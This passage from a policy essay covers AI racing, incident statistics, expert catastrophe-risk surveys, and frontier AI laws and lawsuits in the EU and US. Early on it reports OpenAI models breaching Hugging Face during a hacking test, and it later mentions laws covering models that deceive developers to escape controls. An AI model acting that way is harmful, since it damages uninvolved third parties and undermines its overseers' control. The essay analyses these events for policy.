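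Developers had some warning before the breach. In September 2024, 22 months earlier, OpenAI reported that a model had gone beyond the intended limits of a hacking test, though it had not attacked anyone outside.

Members of Congress Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act a week after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems. A kill switch helps only if somebody notices the problem in time, and the first to announce this attack was Hugging Face, the victim. Requiring developers to test dangerous models in properly sealed environments, with outside inspection, would have addressed the failure more directly.

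Tighter security slowed OpenAI's research, so weaker security had been saving it time. Competition gives a company more reason to want that time, though it would want faster research even without rivals. OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed internal warnings, which is clearer evidence of poor judgement than of fear of a competitor.

### What incident counts measure

Incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. The 2024 total was 56% higher than the 2023 total, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*. These figures count documented incidents, so they don't show that harm from AI is growing at the same rate.

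An incident has no standard size. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a separate monitor that gathers incidents automatically from the news. One of its entries, *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026), covers all three million images. A single such image could also have been one entry if a newspaper had written about it.

The same events can also appear more than once. OECD's *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (February 2026) covers Grok's sexualised images again, this time with a figure of over a million.

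AI incident totals depend heavily on who compiles them. The OECD's monitor found 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database found in all of 2025. The AI Incident Database's records are more reliable because human editors check each one, but they lean towards English-language news and well-known cases. After a scandal, reporters also look for similar stories, which raises the count even if the underlying harm hasn't changed. Stanford HAI notes that past years' totals keep changing as new reports come in.

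Calculating a rate also requires a measure of use. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly doubled between February and October 2025, from about 400 million to about 800 million. If overall AI use grew that fast, a 55% rise in incidents would mean incidents per user had fallen by more than a fifth (1.55 ÷ 2 = 0.78). That wouldn't show that AI became safer, because newspapers never report most harm and people were also using the models for riskier work.

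Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking organisations with and without incidents the same question. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among affected organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests that incidents became more frequent in some organisations without spreading to many new ones, though organisations may have become better at noticing them.

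Researchers can calculate proper rates of harm mainly for self-driving cars, such as crashes per mile, because companies record the miles driven and have had to report crashes since 2021. A reporting rule can therefore be useful even if it prevents no harm directly, because lawmakers can use the data to decide what other rules to make.

### What earlier rules might have cost

A late rule can also save lives if an earlier one would have delayed a product that is safer than what people use now. Arizona's lax approach contributed to Herzberg's death, but it also attracted Waymo, which opened its first driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. In 2025, Waymo's own researchers compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless trips with human driving in the same places. They found that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians.

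The comparison comes from the company and covers too few miles to show much about deaths. At the American average of roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause only about 0.7 deaths over that distance. The possible benefit is still large, because about 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If driverless cars did 1% of the driving and halved the deaths on those miles, they would save about 200 lives a year, and a rule that delayed them by a month would lead to about 17 more deaths.

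That is a good reason not to ban the technology, but a poor defence of what Uber did. Careless companies can delay the benefits of a technology more than a regulator would. A second employee in each test car would have added wages and probably very little delay, while the crash was a much bigger setback. Uber stopped testing on public roads for months and sold the programme in 2020. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in 2024, a little over a year after the dragging.

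For chatbots the trade-off is harder to judge, because some lonely or suicidal people say the products help them. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group and relied on self-reports, so it can't show that Replika saved anyone. The result is still a reason to be careful with a complete ban, but it doesn't excuse companies for letting chatbots flirt with children or for skipping sycophancy tests, since they could offer support without doing either.

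The original image tool could have blocked requests to undress people and kept almost all of its legitimate uses, such as retouching a holiday photograph. In the July breach, stronger containment would have slowed research at OpenAI. That could have delayed useful discoveries, though OpenAI has not said by how much. The weaker containment instead harmed Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in the test.

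## What experts estimate about catastrophe from racing and weak governance

An AI race has not yet caused a catastrophe on the scale people fear, so researchers have asked experts to estimate how likely one is.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Its three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

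For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, with 68 claiming expertise in competition between developers and 155 in governance.

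The experts gave estimates for two scenarios. Under business as usual, companies and governments take no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

| Average estimated chance of catastrophe within five years | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
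| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| Governance failure | About 14% | Between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, the 95% confidence interval for catastrophe from competitive dynamics runs from 12.0% to 21.6%. The estimate for governance failure is less exact, at about 14%, inferred from the range of 14–17% that Saeri and colleagues give for the two risks. With mitigations, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, and governance failure was not among the five that stayed above 10%.

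"Competitive dynamics" covers companies and countries that rush to develop and deploy AI for an advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. The category is broader than racing because it includes competitors who would have hurried anyway. "Governance failure" means that rules and oversight do not keep pace with AI and so cannot manage its risks. It includes regulatory lag and rules that are adopted on time but don't work.

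### The experts' reasons

One expert expected AI companies to behave like car and chemical manufacturers, releasing products even when they privately thought serious harm was probable. This expert thought the pressure would be stronger in AI because the winner may take everything. After reading the other comments, another expert concluded that many severe scenarios begin with companies cutting corners on safety, and changed their scores.

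A more hopeful expert thought the industry could calm the race fairly easily, because developers all want to avoid an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which would turn the public and regulators against them. They could create a jointly owned insurance company to police each other and set minimum standards. The expert was less sure about rivalry between countries.

One expert, who put the chance of catastrophe at 40%, called weak governance a direct cause of racing and unsafe deployment. Another described the hazard externality, in which a company that automates the whole economy could earn trillions but would not have to pay for a disaster that killed everyone. This expert added that each AI company's recklessness endangers the employees of all the others.

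These comments explain the estimates but add little independent evidence that racing is dangerous, because the experts probably drew on much of the same theory as the rest of the field. One of the paper's co-authors, The Anh Han, worked on the race models and the experiment described earlier, and many of the co-authors also took part as experts. One expert treated competition as a major factor in Adam Raine's suicide, but no court has established that it was.

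### Do the estimates fit together?

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and the other six had more than 5%. If the risks were independent, the chance of avoiding all of them would be at most

0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 11%

Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts for the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years. They warn against calculating it from the experts' other estimates, partly because they think catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. Treating the outcomes as independent would give a chance of about 89% or more.

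Correlation between the risks can bring the chance of at least one catastrophe well below 89%, but not below 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities alone. It can't change the expected number of risks that turn catastrophic, which is the sum of their probabilities, or at least 18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1. If the chance of at least one catastrophe were only 21.5%, each catastrophe would have to count under about ten of the 24 headings on average (2.1 ÷ 0.215). If the chance were 50%, the average would be about four.

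One catastrophe could plausibly count under four of the listed risks. If a developer rushes out a model without proper tests, no regulator stops it, and a terrorist uses it to make a biological weapon, the result could count as competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities and weapons. It is hard to believe that one catastrophe would count under ten, because the list also includes environmental harm, toxic content and the devaluation of human creativity. Taken together, the answers imply either that a catastrophe by 2030 is roughly as likely as not, or that the estimates are inconsistent with each other. Each expert may still have been consistent, because different people rated different risks.

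The overlap is especially large for racing. Peter Slattery, one of the study's leaders, called competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in an interview with Burnham (*These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*). Adding the 16.6% for competition to the 14% for governance would therefore count many of the same disasters twice.

It also means that ending the race would not remove the full 16.6% risk, because a terrorist could still misuse a model from a developer that had no rivals. To find the effect of racing, researchers would have to ask how likely a catastrophe is with and without a race, and nobody asked these experts that.

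### What counts as a catastrophe

An expert could give a high estimate for catastrophe while expecting nobody to die, because economic losses also count. One participant pointed out that if a million software engineers, each earning $100,000, were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion. That would count as catastrophic even if AI made society as a whole much richer.

Experts also seem to have applied the threshold differently. In their comments, some treat $20 billion a year as catastrophic, presumably by spreading $100 billion over five years, and one asserts that financial scams using AI already exceed that. An expert who reads the question this way is describing current losses more than predicting a disaster. The FBI recorded almost $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. At that rate, losses would exceed $100 billion over five years, though only the part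 that AI caused should count.

The scale also had a gap between "severe" financial losses, which stopped at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which began at $100 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had no correct option. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to choose the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several types of harm, so a risk could count as catastrophic on privacy grounds alone.

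The answers are still useful, since a loss of $100 billion would matter a great deal. But people who quote the 16.6% as the chance that an AI race will kill a million people are misreading it.

### A second panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and the general public, conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The expert panel had 339 members from industry, academia and policy when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) described it.

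The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. The experts and superforecasters most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure to be the cause.

Both groups also gave a one-in-four chance of such an event by 2031 and even odds by 2035. The 2035 figure assumes that the event happens at all, and the 2031 figure very probably does too, though the institute's wording is less clear there. The overall chance by 2035 is therefore half of 62%, or about 31%, and the chance by 2031 is probably a quarter of 62%, or about 16%. If the chance by 2031 were already 25%, the danger would have to drop sharply over the next four years, which few people expect.

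That is almost the same as the 16.6% that experts in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study gave to competition alone, even though the institute asked about harm from any AI-driven event and set a threshold for deaths 20,000 times lower. Both differences should make the institute's estimate higher. The estimates are close partly because the Delphi study also counted slow economic losses and damage to democracy and privacy, but that doesn't explain all of it, which suggests that the Delphi experts were considerably more pessimistic.

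The institute also asked about a far larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people) within five years. Forecasters gave estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is just a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

| Median expert's chance of the larger catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
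|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists gave very different estimates, but they accepted the same argument about regulatory lag, that speed matters because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether the result would be a catastrophe. Some expected a smaller disaster to prompt protective laws first, as the 1937 deaths from Massengill's medicine did.

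The scenarios describe how capable AI becomes but not why, so the fivefold difference by 2100 doesn't estimate the harm from racing. Progress could be rapid because a single company found a new method, or slow despite intense competition if the technical problems turned out to be hard.

But a rule could lower the risk by making rapid progress less likely. Suppose rapid progress has a 50% chance without a common rule and a 30% chance with one. The rule then lowers the risk by 2100 from 6% (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2%) to 4.4% (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%). For a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, that 1.6-point reduction would save about 13 million lives in expectation.

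The same rule would also delay benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that forecasters in the institute's next survey expected rapid progress to bring over a million fewer deaths from certain diseases and a ten-year increase in life expectancy. A full comparison would have to count both the people who die waiting for a treatment and the people saved by a slower pace.

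The panel's median expert put the chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds at 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Together with the 16% chance of a major harm by 2031, these estimates imply that the first restriction is more likely to come before the first such harm than after it. But blocking one release doesn't set a common rule, and it may not affect models that a company uses only internally. Forecasters who expected a longer wait thought that companies' voluntary restraint would replace government action.

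### The AI Futures Project's 75%

Some forecasters think the danger is far greater. Gan takes a 75% chance of catastrophe under racing from the AI Futures Project, but that figure is a worked example, not the result of a survey or a measurement.

Members of the AI Futures Project expect a race to end very badly. Their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, as they recall in *AI 2040*. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI share human aims.

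*AI 2040* differs from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel partly on timing. The panel's median date for artificial general intelligence is 2050, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. *AI 2040* proposes that the world delay superintelligence, a higher bar than general intelligence, until 2040. Anyone who shared the panel's forecast would expect superintelligence to arrive after 2040 even without a policy to delay it.

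Timing can't explain the whole gap, though, because the panel's median is only 10% by 2100 even if progress is rapid. Different definitions explain some of the rest. If a small group seized permanent power without killing a tenth of humanity, the project would regard that as a catastrophe, but it would not count under the institute's question. The remaining gap reflects disagreement about how hard AI will be to control, which no survey can settle.

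Estimates of how much a particular policy would help are even less certain. One popular proposal would require developers to make a safety case, which must convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects auditors to approve dangerous models anyway. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to approve.

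The estimate depends as much on the auditors as on the rule. If reliable auditors would halve a 75% risk to 37.5%, auditors who wrongly gave in half the time would reduce it only to about 56%, assuming the policy did nothing in those cases. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call their proposals tentative and say they spent most of a week developing them.

### Who answers, and how to read an average

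Experts who worry about AI may be more willing to spend time on a survey about its dangers. Saeri and colleagues could track responses for two of their four recruitment methods. Of the 826 people they invited through those two methods, 163 took part. Other participants volunteered. Only nine participants said they worked at a frontier AI company, and 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America.

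Letting people rate only their own specialities probably raised the figures further, since people tend to specialise in risks they think matter. The 68 specialists in competitive dynamics gave it the joint highest average severity of all the risks, level with dangerous capabilities and weapons. When all 272 experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, though, competitive dynamics did not make the top five. The specialists may know more, but the contrast is a reason not to treat 16.6% as the view of the whole panel.

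That figure is also a mean, which a few very high answers can pull up. The width of its confidence interval implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, if all 68 specialists replied. Nobody can answer below zero, so some answers must have been far above the mean. If seven in ten experts said 5% and the rest said 45%, the mean would be 17% and the standard deviation would be similar, but the median would be 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians, which a few extreme answers barely affect, so comparing its numbers with the Delphi means exaggerates the difference between the panels.

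The 95% confidence interval, 12.0% to 21.6%, shows how much the average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts. It doesn't mean the true risk has a 95% chance of lying in that range, because the whole group could be wrong in the same direction.

These estimates are hard to check because nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes. Forecasters can build one on elections or oil prices, where results come in every year. Waiting until 2030 won't help much. Suppose someone thinks the specialists' 16.6% and a sceptic's 1% are equally likely to be right. If no catastrophe happens by then, their confidence in the specialists should fall only from 50% to 46%, because five years without a catastrophe was likely under both forecasts.

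Experts tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the two groups in a 2022 tournament, where 89 experts and 80 superforecasters made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. In the 2026 survey, however, superforecasters gave the smaller AI disaster a higher probability than experts did. Sceptics who trust superforecasters over AI experts therefore have good reason to doubt the highest estimates of mass death, but not to dismiss the risk of serious accidents.

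Question wording can also distort the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the expert panel, needed a correction after an error involving a question that asked forecasters to predict other people's judgement. A confident forecast of what most panellists will think in 2030 may be a poor forecast of what will be true then.

### Would regulation bring the risk down?

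With pragmatic mitigations, the estimate for competitive dynamics falls from 16.6% to 7%. This 58% drop compares with drops of about 44% for dangerous capabilities and 39% for power centralisation. These figures don't by themselves show that regulation would remove more than half of the danger from racing.

But the scenario doesn't specify any regulation. It covers efforts by companies as well as governments, so the jointly owned insurance company would count as much as a statute. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short and accept that experts may have imagined different policies. One expert might have pictured a treaty with China, and another a few more safety tests.

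The scenario also largely rules out governance failure, because it assumes that governments make sensible and effective efforts to manage AI. The lower estimate shows that experts expect good governance to be safer than bad governance, but not how likely good governance is or how to achieve it.

Average severity also fell by suspiciously similar amounts for all 24 risks, between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale. Measures to cut data centres' energy use have little in common with measures to reduce racing, so many experts may have lowered all their ratings by a similar amount just because someone was trying to address the risks. One participant noticed that the shifts tended to be round numbers, such as 5 or 10 points, and wondered how much of this was cognitive bias.

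MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that voluntary action is not enough and that AI needs enforced rules. The conclusion is reasonable, but it rests mainly on the economic argument that a developer who slows down alone bears the loss while everyone shares the benefit. The survey did not cover which measures would work or what they would cost.

The estimates support that argument in one respect. Spread evenly over five years, 16.6% is about 3.6% a year. That is too low to make two companies prefer slowing down together in Fudenberg and Koh's model, using the invented numbers from earlier. Many of the catastrophes in the Delphi study would also mostly harm people other than the developers, so they would deter developers even less.

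A better test of regulation would describe a single rule, such as four weeks of outside testing before every deployment. Researchers could randomly assign experts to estimate the risk either with that rule or without it. No expert would see both versions, so none could lower a second estimate just because they thought they were expected to.

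## Rules that bind every developer, and ways to make them sooner

A rule that binds every developer removes the disadvantage of being the only careful one. In the earlier two-lab example, both labs cut corners when there is no rule, although each would do better if a rule made them both careful.

A safety rule works only if it covers every serious rival and somebody enforces it. If one lab has to obey and its rival doesn't, the first lab is still the only careful one. The same is true if the rival can cheat unnoticed, so even a lab that likes the rule may break it once it stops trusting the regulator to enforce it.

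### What a rule can require

Most proposed rules would make frontier developers disclose information, test their models, get approval or pay for harm. Some of these duties can slow a race much more than others.

Disclosure takes the least time. Publishing a safety plan or reporting an accident hardly delays a release, but it can slow companies indirectly, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model two companies hold back only if each can see what the other is doing. Disclosure also gives lawmakers evidence for stricter rules.

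A testing requirement can delay every developer's release by the same few weeks, which removes the temptation to test for less time than a rival. But developers can keep training their next models during the tests. And if the rule attaches no consequences to the result, a developer in a hurry can publish a bad score and release the model anyway.

Requiring approval before deployment slows developers the most, because a developer that can't show its model is safe has to wait, even if it is far behind its rivals. How well this works depends on who gives the approval, since Westover expects that auditors under pressure will approve dangerous models. And if only public releases need approval, developers can keep racing with models they use internally, including to speed up their own research.

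Making developers pay for harm lets them set their own pace but gives them a reason to be careful. In the two-lab example, a lab that cuts corners alone gains 18.5 and raises the chance of disaster from 2% to 10%. To cancel that gain, the lab would have to expect to pay about 231 (18.5 ÷ 0.08) after a disaster, more than twice the prize of 100. A company that had staked everything on the race couldn't pay that much, so increasing its legal liability further wouldn't deter it. Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer can charge a careless developer more before anything goes wrong. American nuclear operators have to buy insurance, and they also have to contribute to a shared fund if any of them has a serious accident.

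### The rules in force

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on frontier models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also lists Illinois. The thresholds in these laws are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
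| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Time allowed for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
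| Duties apply from | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, summarise its training data and have a copyright policy. It presumes that models above the threshold carry "systemic risk". Their developers must also attack their own models to find weaknesses, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

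Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and tell a developer to fix a problem. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), July's amendment put the office in charge of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The office can make companies it finds in breach pay its costs.

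The EU's rules come closest to binding all Western developers, because they cover any company that sells in the EU, wherever it is based. A developer can still avoid them by keeping a product out of the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with a model that could interpret images, blaming unpredictable regulation. The rules also don't require approval before release, so a developer can launch first and argue with the AI Office afterwards.

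Such arguments can last a long time. The Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X, in December 2025, almost two years after it opened the case. In early December 2026, the AI Office had held its powers over frontier developers for only four months. If its cases take as long, a developer could release several more models before paying a fine.

California acted faster. A legislator introduced SB 53 in January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect the following January. But Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and imposed liability for catastrophes. Lawfare reports that he considered it a blanket restriction unsuited to the pace of the technology. Almost two years passed between SB 1047's introduction and SB 53 taking effect.

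*California SB 53* (2025), collected in AGORA, requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, meaning ones that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property in a single incident. When it deploys a new frontier model, the developer must summarise its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

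SB 53 makes a race easier to see but does little to stop it. The law requires every large developer to have a framework, but each company decides which capabilities are dangerous and what to do about them. A company can also lawfully weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, so a developer that relaxes its safeguards because a rival has done so may be in full compliance.

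The fines are also small. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, caps them at $1 million per violation and lets only the state's attorney general sue. OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 averaged about $1 million every 20 minutes. A year of revenue at that rate would put the EU's maximum fine for the company at roughly $800 million. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have allowed fines of up to $10 million, or a little over three hours of OpenAI's revenue.

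*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes the law for giving the state no systematic way to check compliance, so that it has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce a rule that a company wrote for itself.

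Defenders of SB 53 see it as a way for lawmakers to learn. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) explains that the state trusts companies to design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and lets public bodies check it. Lawmakers can then write stricter rules with more knowledge than they had in 2025.

This is a good answer to the worry about making bad rules quickly, but it works only if the state gets the right evidence. Legislators narrowed the definition of a reportable incident before passing the bill. A developer that loses control of a model has to report this only if somebody dies or is injured, or if the harm reaches the catastrophic scale. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke deception. Near misses are often the best warning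 of a disaster, but most fall outside this definition.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53, with shorter reporting deadlines and an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also banned the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was the provision most likely to have slowed developers down. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to changes that would bring it closer to California's law and remove the ban.

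These two laws barely conflict, although companies often complain that state laws do. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours, and within 24 when lives are in imminent danger, will meet both sets of deadlines. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting rule in place of its own. The complaint will be more justified if states start to require different tests or safeguards.

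Smaller companies have a different objection, that regulation entrenches their largest rivals. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company the size of OpenAI, but over 3% for one with revenue of $600 million. Revenue thresholds deal with much of this problem, but they also exempt well-funded companies that have no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised billions of dollars before it had anything to sell. Under SB 53, such a company would not need a safety framework even if it had trained the most capable model in the world. A threshold based on spending would cover it and still exempt small firms.

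### The bills in Congress

The three most serious federal bills would go further than any state law. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
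| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a developer must satisfy | No binding federal safety standards | Federal approval before each release | Government safety standards, before internal use as well as release |
| Can regulators limit the growth of capabilities? | No | No | Yes |

The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 set duties, including risk frameworks and outside audits, according to a developer's size. Scott Franklin, a Republican who backed it, said it covered only a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan's revision is still the least prescriptive of the three. Without binding standards, one administration could block a model that the next would allow.

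Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that legislation should require every company to accept independent monitors. He later introduced the MONITOR Act, on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system, which Hashim and colleagues think would largely formalise what the Trump administration already does. Licensing could slow a race more than disclosure would. It also carries the greatest risk of entrenching large firms, because a company with hundreds of compliance staff can apply for a licence more easily than a new competitor can.

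The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that tries to control speed directly. Regulators could make developers set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into building a model, such as computing power. They could also require a minimum level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. Its sponsors also promise civil penalties in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

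Because the SAFE AI Act covers internal use, it would also leave developers less room to race out of sight. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months, slightly longer than the EU has postponed its duties for uses such as hiring. The bill is the only one of the three with a current Republican sponsor, Maloy, but it is still far from having a majority.

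The Senate had already tried and failed to agree. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that by mid-September Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, combined with a ban on state AI laws. Two days later, a coalition of advocacy groups published a letter to Senate leaders demanding binding government standards and independent audits (ARI, 2026). The groups also asked senators not to give up strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

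That same day, Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). One objection is enough to defeat such a request, so the failure doesn't show that most senators opposed the bill. John Kennedy, a Republican, had failed in the same way that month with a bill for an AI "emergency button" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). Unanimous consent can turn a bill into law very quickly, but it suits uncontroversial bills, and both of these were controversial.

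### Older powers as stopgaps

Governments can sometimes restrain a developer without a new statute, as the US government did in June 2026 when it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence for a particular company's product by letter, without a vote in Congress or public comment, so the department can act faster than it could with most other legal tools.

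But an order covering two models from one company is not a common rule. Anthropic's rivals could keep selling their models while Anthropic could not, and that kind of disadvantage discourages developers from being careful. Officials can also use the power against a company they dislike. Export law exists to keep technology from foreign adversaries, so it may not be suited to a model that endangers Americans at home.

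The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry. In 2025 it ordered seven companies to hand over information about companion chatbots. In *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), CBS News reported that the commission had begun a wider investigation that summer into possible violations of consumer protection law. Axios reported later in October that it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives and people at other AI companies. Anthropic warned that the investigation could force it to change how it designs its models.

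Deception law alone encourages companies to promise less. A company that promises careful testing and doesn't do it may have deceived its customers, and it can avoid that risk by promising nothing. SB 53 partly fixes this by requiring large developers to publish a framework and forbidding them to make materially false statements about whether they follow it, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

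California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has made the most direct attempt to hold a developer responsible for July's breach of Hugging Face. His office announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and he sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

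The suit accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and of creating a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). California had laws against both long before SB 53. Bonta filed the suit four months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which is quick by legal standards, but a ruling could take far longer. California counties and cities brought a public nuisance case against makers of lead paint in 2000 and settled it in 2019.

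Four days before Bonta's suit, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a much more ambitious one, asking a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The nonprofits rely on California's ban on unfair business practices and cite statements by the companies' own leaders about the danger to humanity.

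An order against all five would work much like a common rule, since none of them would fall behind the others. It would not bind Chinese developers or American companies outside the case. Unlike Bonta, the plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property, as private parties suing under this law have had to do since 2004. Fear of a future catastrophe does not meet that requirement. A judge may also doubt that a law about business practices allows a court to halt a field of research. The case could still force companies to hand over internal documents, which would help settle how much competition has affected their safety decisions.

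### Laws that need less rewriting

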